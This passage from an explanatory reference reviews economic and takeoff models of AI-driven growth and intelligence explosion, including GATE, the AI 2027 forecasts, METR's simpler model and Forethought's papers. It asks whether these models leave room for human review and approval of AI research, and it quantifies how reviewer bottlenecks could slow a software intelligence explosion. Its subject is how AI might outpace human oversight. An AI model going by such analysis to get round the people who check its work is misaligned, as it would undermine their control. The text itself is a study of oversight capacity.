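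These frictions delay or weaken growth but don't prevent the explosion, because AI eventually takes over every task in all of these runs, even when investors doubt that it will. The results therefore provide little information about human review that continues after AI can do the work.

Many economists expect much slower growth than GATE projects. Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. One of Fradkin's reasons is that new treatments may still need clinical trials, a form of human checking that has a long minimum delay. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep rising very quickly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026)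 get growth of 15% a year by 2030, but only in an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

GATE's simulation results depend on its assumptions, and Epoch AI does not present them as its own forecasts. Epoch recommends using the model for the general pattern of automation rather than for exact numbers.

### Criticism and stated limitations

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch and recommended publishing it after revisions. He praised its treatment of chips, software and bottlenecks, but called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the costs of different AI models "controversial". He asked Epoch to justify the formula for capital adjustment costs and to explain how the cost of running a model changes with its size. Large models usually cost more per word of output, but in GATE a larger training run can make difficult tasks cheaper. Adjustment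 costs and running costs both affect how many digital workers the economy can afford, and so how much work there would be to check.

Golub's only real disagreement was with describing digital workers as labour that accumulates, since he thinks algorithms, software and specialised equipment are what accumulate. He left several points for follow-up work, and the most important for human review is the fixed ρ, which he called a significant limitation. He expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves, and suggests that AI systems that now do routine work for experts could end up supervising them, reversing the usual arrangement in which people check AI. He also asked for more discussion of new tasks that AI might create, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. Reviewing AI's work is another such task, but it can't be added to GATE because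 the model's list of tasks is fixed.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, objected that GATE's assumptions in effect ignore AI that is much faster or better than people. Greenblatt, who had spent about three hours with the paper, also found it unclear how AI would speed up R&D. If GATE included AI researchers that were much faster or better than people, human review would matter more to its results, because each person would have far more work to check.

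Erdil and colleagues list several limitations of their own:

- GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, which probably makes its growth projections too low.
- It reduces all progress in algorithms to a single measure, effective compute.
- It ignores the supply and quality of training data.
- Workers either change tasks instantly or never do.
- A planner replaces competing companies, so there are no prices or wages.
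- Tasks differ only in how hard they are to automate, and no new ones appear.
- Some bottlenecks are missing, including regulation, and the relationship between people and AI is too simple.

Human review is not on the list, though it could fall under the last item. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of human verification, not automation.

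### Two small changes that would add review

A user can already reserve some tasks for people without changing any code. Epoch AI's documentation explains, for example, how to use the investor uncertainty settings to limit automation to 80% of tasks. Epoch finds that, if the limit is high enough, the path up to it usually looks similar to the path without a limit. The paths differ greatly after that. If people do the last 20% of tasks, effective labour can never exceed about 59 times the human workforce, and growth eventually falls back to that of the workforce, which is 0.25% a year by default (a calculation for this reference).

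This setting reserves for humans the tasks that are hardest to automate, but a law might reserve easy ones, such as signing a form. It also has no effect until AI reaches the limit, while real reviewers are needed from the start.

The other change is to make each digital worker use up some human time. GATE currently requires the people working on all tasks to add up to the human workforce, L. A modeller could add one parameter, v, for the share of a person's working time needed to check one digital worker:

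(people doing tasks) + v × (digital workers) = L

Setting v to zero gives the existing model. With v at 0.01, one person can check 100 digital workers, so effective labour cannot exceed 100 times the human workforce, even after AI can do every task and everyone has become a reviewer. If better tools reduced v to 0.001, the ceiling would rise to 1,000 times. If the model instead represented review as extra compute, by raising the number of operations each digital worker needs, there would be no such ceiling, because the planner could buy more chips.

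Either change would affect AI research only by reducing the money available for it. For review capacity to limit research directly, a modeller would also have to add it to the software equation, for example by replacing I with a CES combination of research spending and review capacity.

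## What do the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume about human approval?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes that people direct AI research only until AI can do it better. Neither of its two takeoff models has a separate term for people approving AI's work, and its November 2026 forecast holds only if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Approval rules could matter more in these models than in GATE, where AI never does AI research, because AI ends up doing all of that research far faster than any human approver could follow.

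### A century of research in about a year

The first of the two models, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), came out with the scenario in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a leading AI company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and that its training compute then stops growing. Their median estimate is that the company would need about a year to reach superintelligence by improving software alone.

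They divide that year into three gaps between milestones. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would take without AI's help, then shorten that time with an AI R&D progress multiplier that rises as AI improves.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
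| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

For the coder and both researchers, the company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best employee. "Vastly better" means that the AI's advantage over the best person, expressed as a ratio, is the square of that person's advantage over the median one. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, the superintelligent researcher is worth nine of the best.

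The human-only times are long because of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers have put in about ten years of work by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and that another five years, which increases total effort by half, would bring it level with the best. The next gap is twice as wide, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the second would take 60. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million.

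If the multiplier rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ during a gap, H years of human-only work take

T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

years of calendar time. This formula, worked out for this reference, gives 0.30 years for the 19-year gap and 0.16 years for the 95-year gap, the same as the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. In other words, 95 years of research would take 58 days.

### Where the multipliers come from

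Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because someone still has to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the fivefold gain comes from using compute better. When code is ready almost immediately, a company can give all its chips to its most important project for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which reduces the gain (0.8 to 1). Together the factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

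Part of the saving in compute comes from checks done by AI agents, not humans. The agents look for bugs before each experiment and monitor it while it runs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. The first multiplied a longer list of factors and gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The second starts with every researcher working 30 times as fast. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, which they estimate would cut the pace to 22% of that, for a speedup of about 7. Thirty times as many researchers would multiply this by 3, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. A loss of diversity would then roughly halve the result, giving 26. The third method adjusts the results of a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gives 24.

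The last two multipliers depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In a survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer implied that a company whose researchers all had top-level taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. Two such steps multiply the rate of progress by about 10, which gives the multiplier of 250. The final factor of 8 is a rough estimate.

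### What people do in the AI 2027 forecast

While AI is only a superhuman coder, "elite human scientists" manage large teams of AI agents, choose the experiments and interpret the results. This presumably includes rejecting some of the AI's work. The first multiplier is 5 rather than 100 partly because these human steps are slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore include review at this stage only as an unspecified part of the remaining human work.

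The AI Futures Project writes that "all the labor is automated" once AI becomes a superhuman researcher. The factors behind the figures of 25, 250 and 2,000 do not include the time a person takes to approve something. A footnote also excludes experiments and other "non-cognitive bottlenecks" from the speed at which AI completes tasks. Halving the number of reviewers would not change the forecast from this milestone on, so by the test used earlier, review is absent from the part that covers most of the research.

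Kokotajlo and Lifland don't discuss a company that deliberately slows down either. They define the multiplier for a leading project that "progresses as normal", and they list their dates alongside those from the scenario's "racing ending". They include uncertainty about the multipliers and growth in compute among their limitations. They don't mention review or deliberate slowing there, but they note that the list is incomplete.

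In December 2025, the AI Futures Project added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. It considers such judgment unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The two values given for the same multiplier, 417 and 25, show how much the forecast depends on that judgment.

### Newman's objection and Greenblatt's reply

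Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objects that speed-ups of this size require AI to accelerate practically every detail of AI R&D. Newman lists cleaning data, managing training runs, informal "vibe checks" of new models and safety evaluations alongside designing, running and analysing experiments. Newman calls a forecast of 2,000 "pricing to perfection", because Amdahl's law often starts to limit a system at a speed-up of just 2.

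Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the remaining 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so AI cannot speed up the work as a whole by more than a factor of about 100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of 2, but progress can more than double if AI chooses much better experiments, because each one then teaches researchers more. Newman accepted that this argument works when progress is the product of two factors, but doubted that it works for many different activities.

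Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who also criticised GATE, replied in the comments on Newman's post that Newman had misread the milestones. Each milestone refers to the AI's *weakest* relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to match or beat the best people even at the task that would otherwise slow everything else down, so by definition no activity remains where AI gives little help. One of the forecasters added that the AI could be slightly worse than the best people at a few activities. Greenblatt also recalculated the example. If AI is only as good as people at the 10 slow activities but does them 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt argued that anyone who doubts a multiplier of 1,000 has to base that doubt on a shortage of compute.

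Newman largely agreed, and in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. The broader definitions also mean that AI might take longer to reach the milestones. Newman still found the highest multipliers hard to believe with "relatively static supplies" of compute, real-world data and human experts.

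Greenblatt's reply is right as a point about definitions, but it means the difficulty comes before the superhuman researcher arrives. If checking research is the last skill AI learns, the superhuman researcher arrives late, and takeoff after that is just as fast.

### Approvals that no skill can remove

The reply covers checks that AI can't yet do well, but not signatures that a law or company policy requires from a person. Better AI does not speed up the person who signs, but Greenblatt's limit of 3,000 depends on AI doing the slow activities itself at 30 times human speed.

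Greenblatt allows for this exception in the same discussion, where the argument for large multipliers applies only to work that nothing in the environment delays. Greenblatt's example of an obstacle is being able to run only one experiment, and a required signature is an obstacle of the same kind.

The multiplier shrinks the time spent waiting for approvals along with everything else. If 2 of the 19 human-only years went on waiting for approvals, the forecast would compress them into about 11 days (a calculation for this reference). So it is not enough to reply that approvals slow projects with and without AI equally. Greenblatt gives that kind of reply to another of Newman's objections, which is based on Hofstadter's law, the rule of thumb that projects take longer than planned even when the planners allow for it.

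The problem is clearest in the last gap. A company that held one approval meeting a month would hold 1,140 in 95 years. To hold that many in the 58 days the forecast allows, it would need about 20 a day (this report's calculation).

Kokotajlo and Lifland's point about better experiments is a stronger defence. If people can approve ten experiments a week, and AI makes each experiment ten times as informative, progress becomes ten times as fast with the same reviewers. The rise from 25 to 250 comes entirely from this kind of improvement. But the 25 depends heavily on AI researchers being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, which gives people far more to approve. Reviewers may also need much longer to understand an experiment designed by a superintelligent researcher, so they might approve fewer than ten a week.

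The definitions also exclude some approvals. Lifland told Newman that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI R&D, but mostly not other people's work. This leaves out decisions by a board or a regulator. A commenter called roottwo divided the work of building AI models into six areas, including safety evaluation and legal compliance, and suggested setting those two aside to estimate how quickly a lab could iterate internally. That is reasonable for this narrower purpose, but it removes most compulsory approvals before anyone estimates their effect.

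An older model of Lifland's, from early 2024, has an obvious place for human approvals. *Pseudocode for the model* gives each experiment separate times for design, software design, programming, running and analysis, and adds them up. Better AI shortens every step except running. A modeller could add an approval step that AI doesn't shorten either. Some of the waiting wouldn't slow research, because each team can have up to three experiments under way and could prepare another in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this approach promising but had no time to explore it.

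### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the whole path from existing AI to superintelligence. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI takes over research taste. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete.
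3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The original version dates the first stage by extrapolating the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human.

The same equations apply in all three stages. On each coding task, human and AI labour simply add up, as in GATE. A CES function with a ρ of about −2 combines the tasks. The model then takes roughly the square root of the total, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. A second CES function, with a ρ of about −0.155, combines this coding labour with the compute available for experiments. Its output is experiment throughput, X, and the rest is short:

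dS/dt = T X S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, T is research taste, and β again represents how ideas get harder to find. Research taste is an average over the company's researchers, with AI replacing each person it overtakes. Higher S makes AI better at both coding and research taste, which in turn raises S further.

People therefore appear in two places, as coders and as judges of what to try. Checking code could be one of the coding tasks, and approving experiments could be part of research taste. If a tenth of coding tasks stayed with people, then however many AI coders the company ran, total coding labour could rise at most about 32-fold, or 5.6-fold after the square root (calculated for this reference). By default, though, the automation curve reaches 100%, so no coding task stays with people. No share of research taste is reserved for people either.

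In an online discussion after the launch, one of the modellers acknowledged the gap. The modeller wrote that a more detailed model of how people delegate work to AI coders and review it would be more accurate, but that the team had not worked one out in time.

One parameter may implicitly account for some human review. It measures how many times faster research would go if coding labour were unlimited and nothing else changed, and its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201. In the equation, a shortage of compute for experiments limits this speedup. But someone estimating the parameter might well give a lower number because they imagine colleagues too busy to read all the code.

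If the number includes review, the model treats review wrongly in two ways. It raises the ceiling as compute grows, though more chips don't give reviewers more time. It also multiplies throughput by research taste after applying the ceiling, so total progress can go far beyond it.

As in the earlier CES example, early data would not be enough to determine the ceiling. With 100 times the coding labour, experiments go 1.2 times as fast if the ceiling is 2 and 3.3 times as fast if it is 201 (calculated for this reference, with ρ held at −0.155 and both inputs starting at 1).

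Judged by the test of halving the number of reviewers, the AI Futures Model includes review indirectly in its first two stages, when people still do some of the coding and choosing, but omits it in the third. This omission matters because the model's takeoff results largely concern the later stages. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, and because labs could move to research that needs less compute.

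Other results depend on how fast taste improves. In the median case, better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. The model assumes that compute for experiments will be the main constraint, so Kokotajlo wanted to think more about serial speed bottlenecks, which are steps that have to happen one after another. A compulsory approval before each large training run would be one of those steps.

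### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to one uncertain parameter, which could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has 8 parameters instead of 33. It took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equation is

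dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help.

As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so at 90% automation their labour counts ten times as much. Kwa leaves out the quantity of AI labour, assuming that AI always finishes its share before people finish theirs. As AI improves, f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

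The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032, though another passage of the same text gives mid-2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

METR's model depends on people more than any other model in this section. Halving the human workforce would slow research by 6% to 22% at any level of automation, according to a calculation for this reference that uses Kwa's ranges for the exponents. More AI labour could not make up the loss, though more compute could. The loss is modest because Kwa gives labour a much smaller exponent than compute.

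Human labour as a whole therefore limits the rate of research in this model, but review is only an unspecified part of that labour. The limit also weakens over time, because AI keeps taking over tasks, including checking. A rule that reserved 5% of tasks for people would cap f at 95%. By this report's calculation, research would then be 14% to 43% slower than at 99% automation with the same compute and software. The difference would grow as f rose past 99% in the version without the rule.

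Reserving some tasks for humans limits effective labour more in Kwa's simpler model than in the AI Futures Model. If people keep a tenth of tasks, automation can multiply labour by at most 10 in Kwa's model, compared with 32 for coding labour in the AI Futures Model. Kwa chose the stricter assumption to be conservative, and still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or "is deliberately slowed". Compulsory review would presumably count as deliberate slowing, so even this model is little help in estimating the delay it would cause.

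### Earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), with Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update describes this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and still employ all its engineers, for instance to check what the AI writes, so reaching the milestone does not show that human review has ended.

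In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, because it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to it. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

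Time spent checking AI's code should already lower the measured uplift, but extending the trend assumes that checking will keep getting faster too. If checking always took half of an engineer's day, Amdahl's law would cap uplift at 2, whereas a steadily doubling trend would eventually exceed that cap.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by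 that month.

All the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Several methods support the new date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending engineers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. None of these methods adds a step in which people approve AI's work.

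The 1.7 speed-up is nevertheless some evidence about review, because Anthropic reached it while its staff were still checking code in 2026. The same amount of checking may not be compatible with a multiplier of 25, since people would have many times more work to check each month.

Lifland and colleagues give the 2027 date "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They therefore treat human approval as an optional step. Their forecast applies if companies keep their present checks, but not if companies or governments require approvals that hold up research for months. The summary of the forecast doesn't define a substantial slowdown, so a rule that added a week to each training run might or might not count as one.

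Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody will slow down, but they are not predicting this. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or substantially "pace" it, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their 2027 date would no longer apply if that happened.

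## Do models of a software intelligence explosion leave any work for human reviewers?

Most models of a software intelligence explosion leave human reviewers nothing to do, because they start when AI can replace every AI researcher. Some modellers openly assume that nobody will pause to check the work. Others recommend outside checks on AI research but leave them out of their equations. Several models include a shortage of something other than people, usually compute, and the same equations can be used to work out the effect of a shortage of reviewers.

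### Full automation removes reviewers by definition

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens after AI takes over all AI R&D while computing hardware stays fixed. Their starting point is ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which means AI that can stand in for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. People who review code or approve experiments at such a company can do so remotely, so ASARA replaces them too. Eth and Davidson describe humans at this stage as "completely cut out of the cycle".

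They explain the feedback with a toy model in which each AI writes one paper a month. Once the AIs have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. One example starts with one AI; the first doubling takes 2 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Because the number of AIs also doubles each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. The returns to research, r, are about 1.7 in the first example and 0.63 in the second (calculated for this reference).

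In this model, nobody has to read the papers. Suppose instead that people must check each paper before the AIs can use it, and can check four a month. The first three doublings of the accelerating example take as long as before, since the AIs write at most four papers a month. After that, eight AIs write eight papers a month, but people still check only four. The fourth doubling takes 1.7 months and the fifth 2.5 months, each 50% longer than the one before. At month eight, when the original version reaches infinity, the version with reviewers has completed four doublings. These figures were all calculated for this reference.

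Eth and Davidson look at past research to find out which example is closer to reality. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware stays fixed in their scenario. Like other estimates from past research, these figures already include the time people spent checking, but they are not evidence of what happens when the number of results grows a thousandfold and the number of people stays the same.

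Software progress would still be rapid if it stopped accelerating. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software starts out doubling every month and r is 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

One paper on a software intelligence explosion examines two major obstacles, a shortage of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. It predicts that long training runs will delay an explosion but not prevent it, because better algorithms could make each run shorter than the last. That argument doesn't apply to a review period fixed by law or company policy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the pace once AI produces research fast enough.

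Eth and Davidson leave human review out of their model of acceleration but include it as an optional step in their policy proposals. Their forecast applies only if "social factors" don't slow progress. They also imagine people putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, as governments did with COVID lockdowns. This might hold progress at a steady exponential rate. Among other policies, they suggest that companies commit to staying below some pace, such as five times the recent one, unless they have precautions in place, including third-party sign-off on high-stakes decisions.

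### A simulation that assumes no pauses

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate the size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They define ASARA more precisely: 30 AIs replace each human researcher, and each is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore grows 900-fold at once. Leaving out constants, their equations are

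dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β), with R = L^α C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, and C is the fixed amount of compute available for experiments. Labour rises in proportion to S. The new parameter, α, is the weight on labour as opposed to compute, and its median is 0.5. Because only labour grows, r is now λα/β.

The simulation draws four parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
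|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from more parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software approaches its limits, r falls steadily to zero, so every explosion eventually ends. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years will. For four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" includes gains from both software and compute at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

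All of these probabilities assume "no further human bottlenecks on the pace of progress". Davidson and Houlden exclude, for example, pauses to help people understand developments, to make sure that AI is developed safely, or to assess legal risk. This is the clearest statement about review in any of these models. The 60% is the chance of a large explosion if nobody pauses for these reasons, and the simulation does not estimate how likely such pauses are.

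The median value of r comes from a series of adjustments, none of which accounts for checking AI's work. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer invent algorithms for ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030.

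A small adjustment for checking could matter, because r is 1.2, close to the threshold of 1. If a fixed team of human reviewers accounted for a fifth of labour's weight in the formula, α would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. With the other median values unchanged, r would drop to 0.96 and progress would no longer accelerate. One of Davidson and Houlden's formulas for the initial speed-up would then give 9 instead of 15. After 20 doublings of software, the pace would be about 13% below its starting level, whereas without the reviewers it would have doubled. These figures, calculated for this reference, do not account for software approaching its limits.

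According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a company spends efficiently, the weight on an input equals that input's share of spending. The example therefore describes a company that spends a tenth of its research budget on human review. An earlier example, in which checking took a tenth of all research labour, left r unchanged because AI could do its share of the checking. In this example, by contrast, only people can do the checking, and their number is fixed.

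### Scarce compute and scarce reviewers

Davidson and Houlden's formula has no ceiling, because enough extra AI labour can always make up for a lack of compute. They assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. It is related to the earlier parameter ρ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a σ below 1 means a ρ below 0 and therefore a ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out what follows from other values of σ. Their growth law is

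dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is labour, θ is a constant, and F is a CES function. Their φ equals 1−β in the notation used so far, so it is not the φ in GATE. With compute fixed and AI able to do all the researchers' work, explosive growth requires the following:

| How compute and labour combine | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| They replace each other easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1 |
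| In-between case (σ = 1) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute |
| They are complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The last condition is much harder to meet. When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F levels off however much AI labour a company adds. The growth rate then depends only on A^(φ−1), which rises with A only if φ is above 1, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier to find. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

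K could equally represent the review capacity of a fixed team, since the derivation requires only that K is fixed and that AI labour cannot fully replace it. Even with an r of 2 or 3, progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1.

Researchers still disagree about whether compute is a bottleneck. Eth and Davidson give several reasons why it might not be. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI could design better experiments or turn to methods that need little compute, such as improved prompting. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

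The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model challenges the first of these reasons. If the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because its largest model grows in effective size as fast as its capacity for experiments.

Some of these workarounds would also help reviewers. People could approve better experiments, and they could check a sample of results and draw conclusions about the rest, much as researchers extrapolate from small models. Experiments that use less compute would instead add to reviewers' work, because the same chips would produce more results for each person to check.

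Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measure how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The basic version of the estimate gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. The version based on near-frontier experiments gives −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the two inputs would be perfect complements.

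The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not distort their two estimates, but a change in the ratio over time could. Making the same estimates for reviewers would require data on their hours and pay, and Whitfill and Wu's headcounts don't even separate researchers from operations staff.

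In Whitfill and Wu's equations, compute can be a rate-limiting input, but the equations do not include human review. People appear only in the labour term, L, which is the sum of human and AI labour. GATE also adds the two together for each task that AI can do.

AI can increase review capacity by helping people read code and interpret results. Whitfill and Wu's algebra also shows how much help would be enough. Suppose review capacity grows in proportion to A^v, where v measures how much better software helps reviewers. When reviewers are the scarcer input, the condition becomes φ + vλ > 1, or equivalently v > 1/r. Each doubling of software efficiency would then have to increase the amount people can check by at least 78% if r is 1.2, or at least 44% if r is 1.9 (calculations for this reference). AI tools that make reviewers 10% or 20% faster with each doubling would slow the decline but not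 restore the acceleration.

### Tasks that AI takes over slowly

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for research that AI has only partly automated. It models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

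Their most relevant result for human review is that bottlenecks from hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, in which people move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do, helps to explain why speed matters. With ρ at −0.5, effective labour can double each time the share of tasks left to people falls by about 21% (this report's calculation). A fall from 10% to 7.9% has the same effect as a fall from 1% to 0.79%. Acceleration can therefore continue while people remain necessary, provided their share keeps shrinking and there is enough AI labour to do the rest.

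A rule that reserved some approvals for people would eventually stop their share from shrinking. If people had to keep 5% of research tasks, effective labour could rise at most 8,000-fold if ρ were −0.5, or 400-fold if ρ were −1 (calculated for this reference). Both limits allow a great deal of progress, but they again assume that everyone whose work AI takes over becomes an equally good reviewer.

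Tadepalli doubts that numbers alone can make up for a lack of ability. If they could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates efficiency, which adds AI workers, from capability, which widens the range of tasks they can do. The same objection applies to review, since a thousand people who don't understand a new training method may not be able to replace one who does.

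Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks from tasks that AI has yet to take over. Human review could be one of these tasks, so they address it only indirectly. Chan and colleagues, who cite the same result, point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress.

### Feedback strength as a product

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram in which arrows connect inputs to outputs. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In their main calculation, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

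(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

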